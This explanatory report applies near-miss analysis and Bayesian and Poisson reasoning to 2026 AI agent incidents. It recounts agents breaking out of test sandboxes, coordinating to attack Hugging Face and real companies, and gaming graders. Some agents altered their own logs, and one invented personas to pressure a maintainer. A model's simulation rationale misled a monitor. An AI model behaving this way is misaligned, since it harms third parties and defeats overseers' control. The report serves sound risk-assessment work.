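# How near-miss incidents with AI agents should change estimates of loss-of-control risk

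## What near misses are and how evidence changes a probability

A near miss is an event that did not lead to a catastrophe but could have if more had gone wrong. Airlines and nuclear plants have studied near misses for decades because disasters in those industries are too rare to learn much from alone, and hospitals have since adopted the practice. Similar evidence now exists for artificial intelligence. Some researchers and governments worry that AI systems could act against human intentions in a way that people cannot stop. Nobody has seen a catastrophe of that kind, so anyone estimating its probability has to reason from smaller events.

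The smaller events involve AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) describes incidents that leading developers disclosed between May and September 2026, in which their agents acted beyond the limits their operators had approved. During one company's internal testing, agents improvised a message board and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other models reached real companies that a test environment should have kept them from reaching, and one got into a government statistics portal. People regained control every time. A United Nations scientific panel nevertheless treated the largest case as an early warning and called for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine.

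Suppose a forecaster had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% before May. Since then, agents have got out of their test environments, which looks bad, and people have stopped them, which looks fairly good. Either raising or lowering the estimate can be right, depending on what the forecaster believed beforehand and on details of the incidents that this summary leaves out.

### Near misses, precursors and barriers

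A cook puts a pan of oil on a lit burner, goes to answer the door and forgets the pan. The oil begins to smoke. The smoke alarm sounds, the cook runs back and turns off the gas, and the house is undamaged.

The forgotten pan is the initiating event, meaning the first failure on a path to an accident, after which the house depends on the remaining safeguards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term in the same way. Its glossary entry *Event tree* describes an initiating event as a challenge to a plant's operation that ends in safe recovery or damage to the reactor core, depending on which systems work. The safeguards are barriers, meaning anything that stops an incident from going further. In the kitchen, they are the alarm, the cook's return, a lid to smother the flames and finally the fire brigade. For an AI agent, they include the isolation of the test environment, monitoring,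 human response and the model's own restraint.

The smoking pan is a near miss. "Precursor" is a broader term that covers near misses on a known path to an accident and weaknesses in a safeguard that someone finds before anything happens, such as a dead battery in the smoke alarm.

Exposure is the number of opportunities for an incident, here the number of times anyone in the house fries something. One smoking pan suggests a careful household after ten years of daily frying, but not after the first week. A Georgetown University news story on airline safety research reports both incidents and exposure for John F. Kennedy International Airport. In a month of surveillance data, aircraft there came within three seconds of a possible collision 8 times in 148,883 aircraft interactions, or about once in every 18,600.

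Safety specialists define near misses differently. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) uses a strict definition: an almost complete progression toward an accident, lacking one other event. That is probably too strict for the AI incidents of 2026, since several more things would have had to go wrong before any of them became a catastrophe. A looser definition can be too broad, because anything is a near miss if enough further failures are imagined. The NRC defines an accident sequence precursor as an observed event or condition that could result in core damage when combined with one or more postulated events. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* points out that the agency does not allow just any postulated event. If it did, every minor fault would count as a precursor, because it could be paired with a ruptured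 reactor vessel. The further failures must be ones that could credibly have followed, given the state the system was in.

It is doubtful that anyone can apply that test to AI precisely. *The Accident Precursors Project* (National Academy of Engineering, 2004) warns that a precise definition of reportable precursors may be impossible for new or immature technologies, or where no quantitative risk analysis exists. Both conditions hold for AI agents. A precise definition can also exclude real near misses. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes a close call between two aircraft above New York's La Guardia Airport that controllers did not report because the event did not formally count as an operational error.

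Carl Macrae, a patient safety adviser, discusses how to judge a near miss's distance from disaster in Risk & Regulation's *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010). He begins with a Boeing 747 that drifted off course while landing at Heathrow in fog in November 1989, aborted the landing, and cleared a hotel by little more than 12 feet. That aircraft was feet and seconds from disaster, but most events that risk managers now study are not so close. Air traffic controllers, for example, worry about two aircraft that come within five nautical miles of each other. Macrae argues that such an event is separated from an accident by the human, social and technical controls still able to stop it. On this view, an AI incident's distance from catastrophe depends on the barriers that remained, so an alarming incident may have been far from catastrophe if several strong ones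 were left, and an unremarkable incident may have been close.

### What counts as losing control

For AI, the disaster that a near miss stops short of is usually called "loss of control", but the term's meaning differs among the main reports on the subject.

The broadest of three recent definitions of loss of control comes from *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND. It applies the term to situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Because the consequences need only be potentially catastrophic, an agent that evades human oversight and does modest damage could qualify. The report also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger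 an emergency response.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines loss of control more strictly, as a hypothetical state in which a system has diverged so far from its authorized constraints that the operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. This definition is still open to interpretation, because an operator who halts an agent after it has copied private files has constrained the outcome but cannot revert it. The institute also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers worrying behavior seen only in research or controlled evaluations, Levels 2 to 4 cover increasingly common and serious incidents in deployed products, and Level 5 is a fundamental compromise of control. An agent that starts in an evaluation and ends up inside a real company's systems does not fit neatly into any of the lower levels.

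Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describe three degrees of loss of control instead of giving a single definition. For *The Loss of Control Playbook* they reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic losses. They sorted these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" is an event that causes some harm but that people contain fairly easily, with losses below about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted US government threshold for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction. The scheme uses a single economic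 estimate for both severity and persistence, so it cannot really distinguish a brief, terrible event from a milder one that nobody can stop.

Official definitions also differ on whether loss of control means that people cannot regain it, as Stix and colleagues show. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". A coding agent that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing meets the European definition but not the report's. The same is roughly true of the agents of 2026. People who agree on every fact may therefore disagree about whether loss of control "has already happened" or is hypothetical, because they define it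 differently.

In this report, catastrophic loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and cause very great harm, and people cannot regain control. It includes the Strict degree, as well as disasters short of extinction in which people never regain control. It excludes the Bounded degree, in which people eventually contain the damage. This exclusion is a choice, and an insurer or a cybersecurity agency might reasonably want a separate forecast for Bounded events. The 2026 events were loss-of-control incidents, in which an AI agent acts outside what its operators authorized and people later stop it. The problem is how to use these smaller incidents to estimate the probability of catastrophic loss of control by a stated date.

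### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard result in probability theory for revising a belief when evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule then takes one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true as if its rival is. To use invented numbers, a forecaster might start with a 10% probability of catastrophe and judge that an incident is three times as probable if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%.

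Counting gives the same answer. If 10 of 100 possible worlds are heading for catastrophe, and the incident occurs in 6 of those 10 (60%) and 18 of the other 90 (20%), then it is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe. The incident occurs in 24 worlds in total, and 6 of them end in catastrophe, so a forecaster who learns that it has occurred should put the probability of catastrophe at 25%.

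No incident occurs in the other 76 worlds, and 4 of those (about 5%) end badly. To be consistent, a forecaster who would raise their estimate from 10% to 25% after the incident should lower it to about 5% if the period ends without one.

How far an incident should move a forecast depends on the ratio and the starting probability, not on how frightening the incident is. If capable agents would be about as likely to try to escape a badly configured test in safe worlds as in dangerous ones, the ratio is close to 1 and the forecast should hardly move. Forecasters who agree on what an incident showed can still disagree widely about the risk. With a ratio of 3, one who started at 1% moves to about 3%, while one who started at 50% moves to 75%.

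### The risk, the estimate and the repair

Arguments about near misses often fail to distinguish between the actual risk, someone's estimate of it, and the change in the risk once people repair a fault. In the kitchen example, again with invented numbers, a household believes its smoke alarm works and puts the chance of a serious fire this year at 1 in 1,000. But the battery died in the spring, and the chance has been 4 in 1,000 ever since. When the cook tests the alarm in the autumn and finds it dead, the household's estimate rises to 4 in 1,000 while the risk stays the same. The risk falls back once the cook fits a new battery.

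The estimate should fall as well, but perhaps not all the way, since people who forgot one battery may have forgotten other things. If it falls to 2 in 1,000, the household is right to be more worried than it was in the summer, even though it is now safer.

An AI developer that finds and fixes a misconfigured test environment is in a similar position. It can truthfully report that the risk is lower than on the day before the repair, but last year's forecast may still have been too low, and this year's may need to be higher. Much depends on how much the repair covers. Bouke treats the chance that an agent escapes on a given attempt as the product of two factors: the chance that it tries something out of bounds and the chance that the boundary lets the action succeed. Halving either factor halves the chance of escape. Better isolation mainly lowers the second factor and may leave the agent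 as likely to try as before, although Bouke cautions that the two factors are not cleanly separate causes, because what an agent tries depends partly on what its surroundings permit.

### A barrier failed, a barrier held

Every near miss includes a failure and something that kept it from spreading, as when a cook forgets a pan and the alarm goes off. In the cases where AI agents got out and were caught, one barrier failed and another held, but people tend to focus on only one of those facts. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people who interpret near misses as disasters that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks. Seeing them as disasters that almost happened counters this effect.

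The alarmed reading is sometimes wrong, as another invented example shows. An engineer has tested the last barrier around a group of agents so often that she knows it lets 1 breakout in 100 through. She does not know how often agents break out, and thinks the chance in any month is equally likely to be 10% or 60%. Her colleague knows how often breakouts occur, but thinks the barrier is equally likely to be excellent (it fails 1 time in 100) or poor (it fails half the time).

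During the next month there is one breakout, and the barrier stops it. The engineer now leans heavily toward the higher breakout rate, and her estimate of the chance that an agent gets all the way out in a given month rises by about half, from 0.35% to 0.53%. Her colleague now leans toward the view that the barrier is excellent. His estimate of the chance that it fails drops from about 26% to 17%, and his forecast falls by about a third. Both updated correctly, but their forecasts moved in opposite directions because she had been unsure about the breakout rate and he had been unsure about the barrier. With AI agents, forecasters are unsure about both.

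Organizations face this problem whenever serious events are few. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, describe how organizations turn infrequent events into interpretations of history, and how the need to agree on an interpretation competes with the need to get it right. More detail about each event can help. The US government table *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC)* separates incidents in which the aircraft missed each other by chance from those in which they would probably have collided if neither pilot had acted. No barrier prevented a collision in the first group, so it is wrong to say of those incidents that "a barrier held". Chance and a barrier can both play a part in the same incident. The crew at Heathrow aborted the landing, which was a barrier working, but Macrae also credits providence for the last few feet. To sort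 the incidents of 2026 this way, a forecaster has to know which barriers failed, in what order, and what finally stopped the agents.

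## What happened in the 2026 incidents and which barriers failed

To sort an incident this way, a forecaster first writes out a timeline and picks the initiating event. The forecaster then lists the barriers between that event and something much worse, and marks each one as failed, held or never tested. In the kitchen, the alarm and the cook's return held. Nobody reached for the lid or called the fire brigade, so those barriers were never tested. A barrier that someone deliberately switched off beforehand also counts as untested. Switching it off may have been a serious mistake, but the incident cannot show how well the barrier works.

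The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best case to practise on because OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have each published an account of it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that OpenAI was running. In each of its 898 tasks, an AI agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw does not lead to the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test included 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, but could reach a shared service for installing software packages.

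Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Late on July 8, an agent with an impossible task noticed that others were using the same package service and left a request for help where they could see it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

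The agents quickly worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they did not simply submit it. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so hundreds of them began looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and the agents could have received full marks about two days before they broke into Hugging Face.

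On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet. The next day agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on its servers, and about 700 agents eventually took part. In under 13 hours they went from access to one server to administrator access across several clusters of machines. OpenAI's technical report counts 41 compromised servers and four stolen private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

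A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12. The investigators think an outside process killed them but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

The accounts disagree somewhat about motive. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents looking for solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score.

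### The barriers that failed

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but both barriers depended on the package service. Agents could leave messages in it, and flaws in it let them send requests to the outside world. Engineers call this a common cause, a single fault that makes several barriers fail, or several agents misbehave, together. The impossible tasks were another common cause, because they gave many agents the same reason to cheat at the same time. 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

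Human response also failed, more than once, before the attack began. OpenAI's technical report describes a series of warnings:

- In May, during training, agents left notes for one another in the package service and reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed both kinds of behavior.
- On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
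- On July 4 heavy traffic from agents crashed the service. Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, took it offline, closed the flaw and rebuilt it, which also erased the messages.

Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new message board by the end of the next day. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not grasp the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

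The choice of initiating event therefore changes the result. If the timeline starts on July 8, human response appears to be a barrier that worked, though late, whereas a timeline starting in May includes at least two earlier failures of that barrier. The earlier start is probably better, because the agents misused the same service in much the same way in both periods, and OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board existed. In Bouke's terms, the July repair made it harder for the agents to succeed by one route but did not make them less inclined to try.

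Most of the agents also failed to restrain themselves. Wijk and colleagues count 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the activity as unethical and outside their task. One agent hesitated because a real company would be harmed, but went ahead after another agent posted permission it had no authority to give. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data, but they could not stop the attack because hundreds of others were willing to continue.

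Finally, Hugging Face's outer defenses failed, and some of the weaknesses were ordinary. noze's summary of the company's later report, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, attributes much of the spread to a shared account that had far more permissions than it needed because of an old configuration error.

### The barriers that held, and those never tested

Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion, but only after the agents had been inside for about two days, over a weekend. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses language models to sort security signals and connect related ones. According to noze, several layers of the company's defenses had produced signals during that time, but neither staff nor software had connected them or given them enough priority. The company has since changed its alerts so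 that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face's staff were also lucky, or at least had help that nobody has explained. The attack by 700 agents had largely died down a day before the lockout, so it would be wrong to credit the company's defenses with ending it.

OpenAI took longer to discover what its agents were doing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. Its agents had meanwhile turned to OpenAI's internal research systems, and on July 19 their activity there set off an alert. Staff connected the two cases on July 20, when they found credentials that Hugging Face had already identified as stolen. OpenAI discovered that its agents were the attackers because they had also broken into its own systems. Hugging Face might have traced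 the attack to OpenAI anyway, since its investigators had found the address of OpenAI's package service in their evidence.

Shutting everything down took several more days. OpenAI began stopping the tests almost at once and by July 23 reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but on July 29 it found one more version still in use. Stopping the first group of agents also had not removed the material they left in the system, and on July 19 agents running on a different unreleased model found it and used it to regain administrator access.

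Two of OpenAI's most relevant barriers were never tested because the company was not using them. The first is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI did this for many training runs but not for these evaluations. It now claims that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but those monitors are a later version of the system, and OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident in detail. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff who received one let the run continue.

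The second is the filters and instructions that OpenAI uses in its public products. The company switched these off or left them out to measure the models' full ability. In later experiments, agents with the public product's instructions and surrounding software were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. This is encouraging for ordinary customers but of little help in tests designed to run without these safeguards.

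The incident also barely tested whether staff inspecting the agents' records could work out what the agents had done if the agents were trying to hide it from them. Many agents wanted to alter those records, but the reasoning that investigators examined was about the automated grader, not people.

### How good the evidence is

The outside investigation is unusually detailed, but OpenAI controlled much of its scope. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company over three visits. OpenAI set the period under study as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The scope excluded the May episodes, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems after July 13, and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI's own account is the only source for those parts of the barrier list.

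OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators say that nothing removed was important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise, and one of those exceptions concerns how OpenAI trained the research model. The company also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, and they could not run the research model themselves. They took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

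The records were not fully reliable. Agents had altered the account of their own actions in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators examined. Every alteration they found was a small and obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the tampering OpenAI observed reached the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements seem compatible only if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received.

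There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and often adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

The sequence of events is still probably sound, because Hugging Face reconstructed its side from its own logs and the dates largely agree. Claims about why the agents acted are weaker, because they depend on reasoning that models wrote and another model selected.

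### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first review had missed. In all four cases, a Claude model was attempting a hacking exercise built by the same outside contractor, Irregular. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration error that neither company had noticed.

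Isolation counts as a failed barrier even though no model had to break out of anything, because both companies were relying on it without realizing it wasn't working. A filter that a developer knowingly turns off is different, because the developer is no longer relying on it.

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. Over four runs, it broke into that company's systems, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In each run it recognized at some point that the target was real but continued, and no barrier seems to have stopped it.

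Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The repository's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, which limited the number of victims but did not prevent the further break-in at the security company.

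An internal research model broke into one company's application after scanning about 9,000 possible targets. It then identified the target as real and stopped, although reruns suggest it stopped partly by luck. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic has studied that case less closely.

None of the affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. The earliest of the three incidents in the first report was in April, and Anthropic identified all three on July 24. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

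### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and test setup around a model. On this view, Claude attacked real systems because it was misinformed about where it was. The company was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped.

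By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. In a longer assessment, it attributed the behavior to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it had been wrong to make strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

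The case against Mythos 5 is the strongest. In its reasoning, it repeatedly returned to the idea that it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognize a real system. In reruns, clearer signs that the setting was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions until the evidence became unambiguous. During the incident, it had also remarked several times that its next step would work whether or not the setting was real. The model's internal activity also supported the case against it, but only weakly.

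Opus 4.7 is a less clear case. It correctly identified a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. This was careless, but its instructions did not specify which systems were off limits, and it was much less likely to attack when Anthropic added hints that it lacked permission.

The September diagnosis is better supported than the July one because it does not depend only on the model's own explanations. In July, Anthropic identified one main failure, isolation, which engineers could repair. In September, it added a failure of the model's own restraint, for which it could not find a single root cause. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and it found no coordination between agents, no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. Both diagnoses are the company's own, though METR has agreed to investigate independently.

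Biased reasoning can also defeat more than one barrier. Anthropic later tested several monitors on the transcripts. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's argument that it was in a simulation misled that monitor too. Anyone who treated the model's restraint and the monitor as independent barriers would therefore have overestimated the protection they gave.

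### The British test, Meta and Google

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between July 25 and 28, days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

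AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had the developers' filters turned off, so the barrier that failed was the models' restraint rather than isolation. A person outside the test stopped the worst attempt. AISI's general security monitoring then flagged unusual data leaving its systems on July 28, and staff ended every run within an hour. The institute admits that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

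Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, although it was used in only 43 of the runs. That fits Anthropic's September diagnosis, since the model misbehaved again in a test with a different setup. But most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they are closer to one event than to 17. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, much as ExploitGym's impossible tasks had.

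Much less is known about the Meta and Google incidents. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service after an error by Irregular gave the model internet access, CTV News reported. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the model had changed the other company's internal systems. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) calls Meta's statement very brief and vague. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May, again during a test run by Irregular, according to a news report quoted by the software developer Willison (2026) on his weblog. Google confirmed this months later.

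The table gives the time from the first known outside break-in or unauthorized action to its discovery, except where it states another starting point.

| Incident | Main barrier that failed | What stopped it | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | Isolation; earlier human response; agents' restraint | Unexplained halt of many agents, then Hugging Face's lockout | Hugging Face: about 2 days; OpenAI: 11 days from the new message board |
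| Claude Opus 4.7 | Isolation; model's restraint | No barrier identified | Up to about 3 months |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Isolation; model's restraint | Repository's checks, in part | Up to about 3 months |
| Anthropic research model | Isolation | Model's restraint, late | Up to about 3 months |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Isolation | No barrier identified | About 7 months |
| AISI test | Models' restraint | Project maintainer, then AISI's monitoring and shutdown | Up to 3 days |
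| Meta's model | Isolation | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Google's Gemini | Isolation | Unclear | Unclear |

Six of the eight rows involve tests that Irregular built or ran, so the rows are not all independent evidence, and a few mistakes at one contractor may explain most of the failures of isolation. The failures of restraint are harder to attribute to a contractor, because they occurred in models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and they also occurred in AISI's test, where internet access was intentional.

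## Counting incidents and the opportunities for them

How worrying the eight incidents are depends on how many opportunities there were for incidents, but companies seldom publish how many tests they run. Anthropic published its number in July, so its review is the best one to work through.

### A rate from Anthropic's review

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That is about one per 47,000 runs.

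Luck has a large effect on a number as small as three. Statisticians usually describe counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of seeing k events when the expected number is λ:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

If the true rate is three incidents per 141,006 runs, a batch of that size will contain exactly three incidents only 22% of the time. It will contain none 5% of the time and six or more 8% of the time. One lab could therefore report no incidents and another six, even though both ran the same risk.

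A forecaster has to work backwards from the count to the rate. The usual method is to exclude rates that would make a count of three surprising. Three or more incidents would occur only 2.5% of the time if the expected number were 0.62, and three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time if it were 8.8. The rates between those limits form the 95% interval, about 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000, or one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. The interval spans a 14-fold range even if the review missed nothing and every run was alike.

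The result also depends on what the forecaster counts. The three incidents took place in six runs, because the agent attacked the same company in four of them, so counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate. The forecaster could equally well count only the single misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular, that left internet access open in all six runs.

| Unit | Number | Rate per 100,000 runs | 95% Poisson interval |
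|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | 1 | 0.7 | 0.02 to 4.0 |
| Incident | 3 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 6.2 |
| Affected run | 6 | 4.3 | 1.6 to 9.3 |

The bottom row's interval is narrower than the evidence supports. Its ends differ by a factor of about 6 instead of 14, but four of the six runs repeated one exercise, so the second, third and fourth of those added little new evidence. In the top row, test runs are the wrong measure of exposure because the incident was a misunderstanding between two companies. The number of contractors or testing agreements would be a better measure.

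### The few runs that carried the risk

All three rows treat every run as equally risky, which is almost certainly wrong. Claude reached real companies through internet connections that should not have been there, and properly sealed runs had no such connections. Suppose 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had an open connection. The incident rate among those runs would be 3 in 1,000, about 140 times the overall average, and the rate among the other 140,006 would be zero.

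The difference matters when someone uses the rate to predict. If the company doubles its testing next year, the average implies six incidents. But if better checks cut the number of runs with an open connection to 100, a rate of 3 in 1,000 gives an expected 0.3 incidents. If a new contractor makes the old mistake in 10,000 runs, the same rate gives 30. A forecaster would learn more from the number of misconfigured runs than from another 100,000 sealed runs.

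Finding no incidents in the sealed runs would not show that they were safe, either. When three incidents are expected, there is a 5% chance of seeing none, so 140,006 runs without an incident are still just about compatible with a rate of 2 per 100,000, which is as high as the overall average. OpenAI's agents also had no open connection, and they got out through flaws in a shared service.

The UK AI Security Institute's test gives a rough idea of how high the rate can be when agents have internet access. Unauthorized actions occurred in 10 of its 122 runs, or about 8%. The share of affected runs in Anthropic's review was nearly 2,000 times smaller. The comparison is imperfect because the institute counted actions less serious than break-ins, and one agent was responsible for most of them. Even so, a gap that large is hard to explain unless the runs in Anthropic's review differed greatly in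 risk.

### Incidents the first search missed

The fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, was in a set of transcripts that the July search had overlooked.

The basic correction for incomplete detection is a division:

estimated incidents = incidents found ÷ probability of finding each one

Dividing the number of incidents found by the probability of finding one gives a useful estimate of the total only when that probability comes from separate evidence. The July search found three of the four incidents now known, or 75%, so dividing 3 by 0.75 just returns the known total of 4. A developer could estimate the probability separately by hiding records of staged incidents among the real ones and counting how many its search recovers. If it recovered half (an invented figure), finding three real incidents would suggest six in all, and the estimated rate would rise from 2.1 to 4.3 per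 100,000 runs. The missed transcripts also count towards the number of runs, so adding the fourth incident without increasing the original 141,006 runs would slightly overstate the rate.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from work unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

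That is reassuring, though not as much as the size of the search suggests. A method that catches only half of incidents would still catch four out of four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it ran the scan. The reviewer was also a Claude model, and Mythos 5's reasoning misled another of Anthropic's monitors. If a persuasive transcript can mislead the reviewer, the search may miss the most worrying incidents more often than the mild ones, and dividing the count by one average detection probability cannot correct for that.

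The wider search gives a rate of four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, which is some 2,500 times lower than the July figure. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, most of which probably gave agents little opportunity for such an incident, and not because agents had become safer. The July figure is therefore the better guide to the rate in hacking tests, for which the later figure is almost no use.

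The share of incidents detected can also change over time. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. If so, the number of incidents could grow while the number detected stays the same. For example, if the detection rate fell from 50% to 25%, ten detected incidents would suggest a total of 40 rather than 20.

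### Are 1,200 agents one trial or 1,200?

The Poisson calculation assumes that one incident does not make another more likely. That assumption was far from true in the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 agents shared a message board.

Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem. People in one household tend to resemble each other, so interviewing all five is less informative than interviewing five strangers. For a single group of n members, the equivalent number of independent observations is:

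n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two members. It is 0 if they behave independently and 1 if they always do the same thing. With n = 1,200 and a hypothetical ρ of 0.1, the agents count as about 10 independent ones. With a ρ of 0.01 they count as about 92, and with a ρ of 1 they count as one. Adding more agents to the 1,200 hardly helps when ρ is 0.1, because the equivalent number of independent agents can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ.

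Nobody has measured ρ for the July attack, but experiments now provide evidence that it can be high. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

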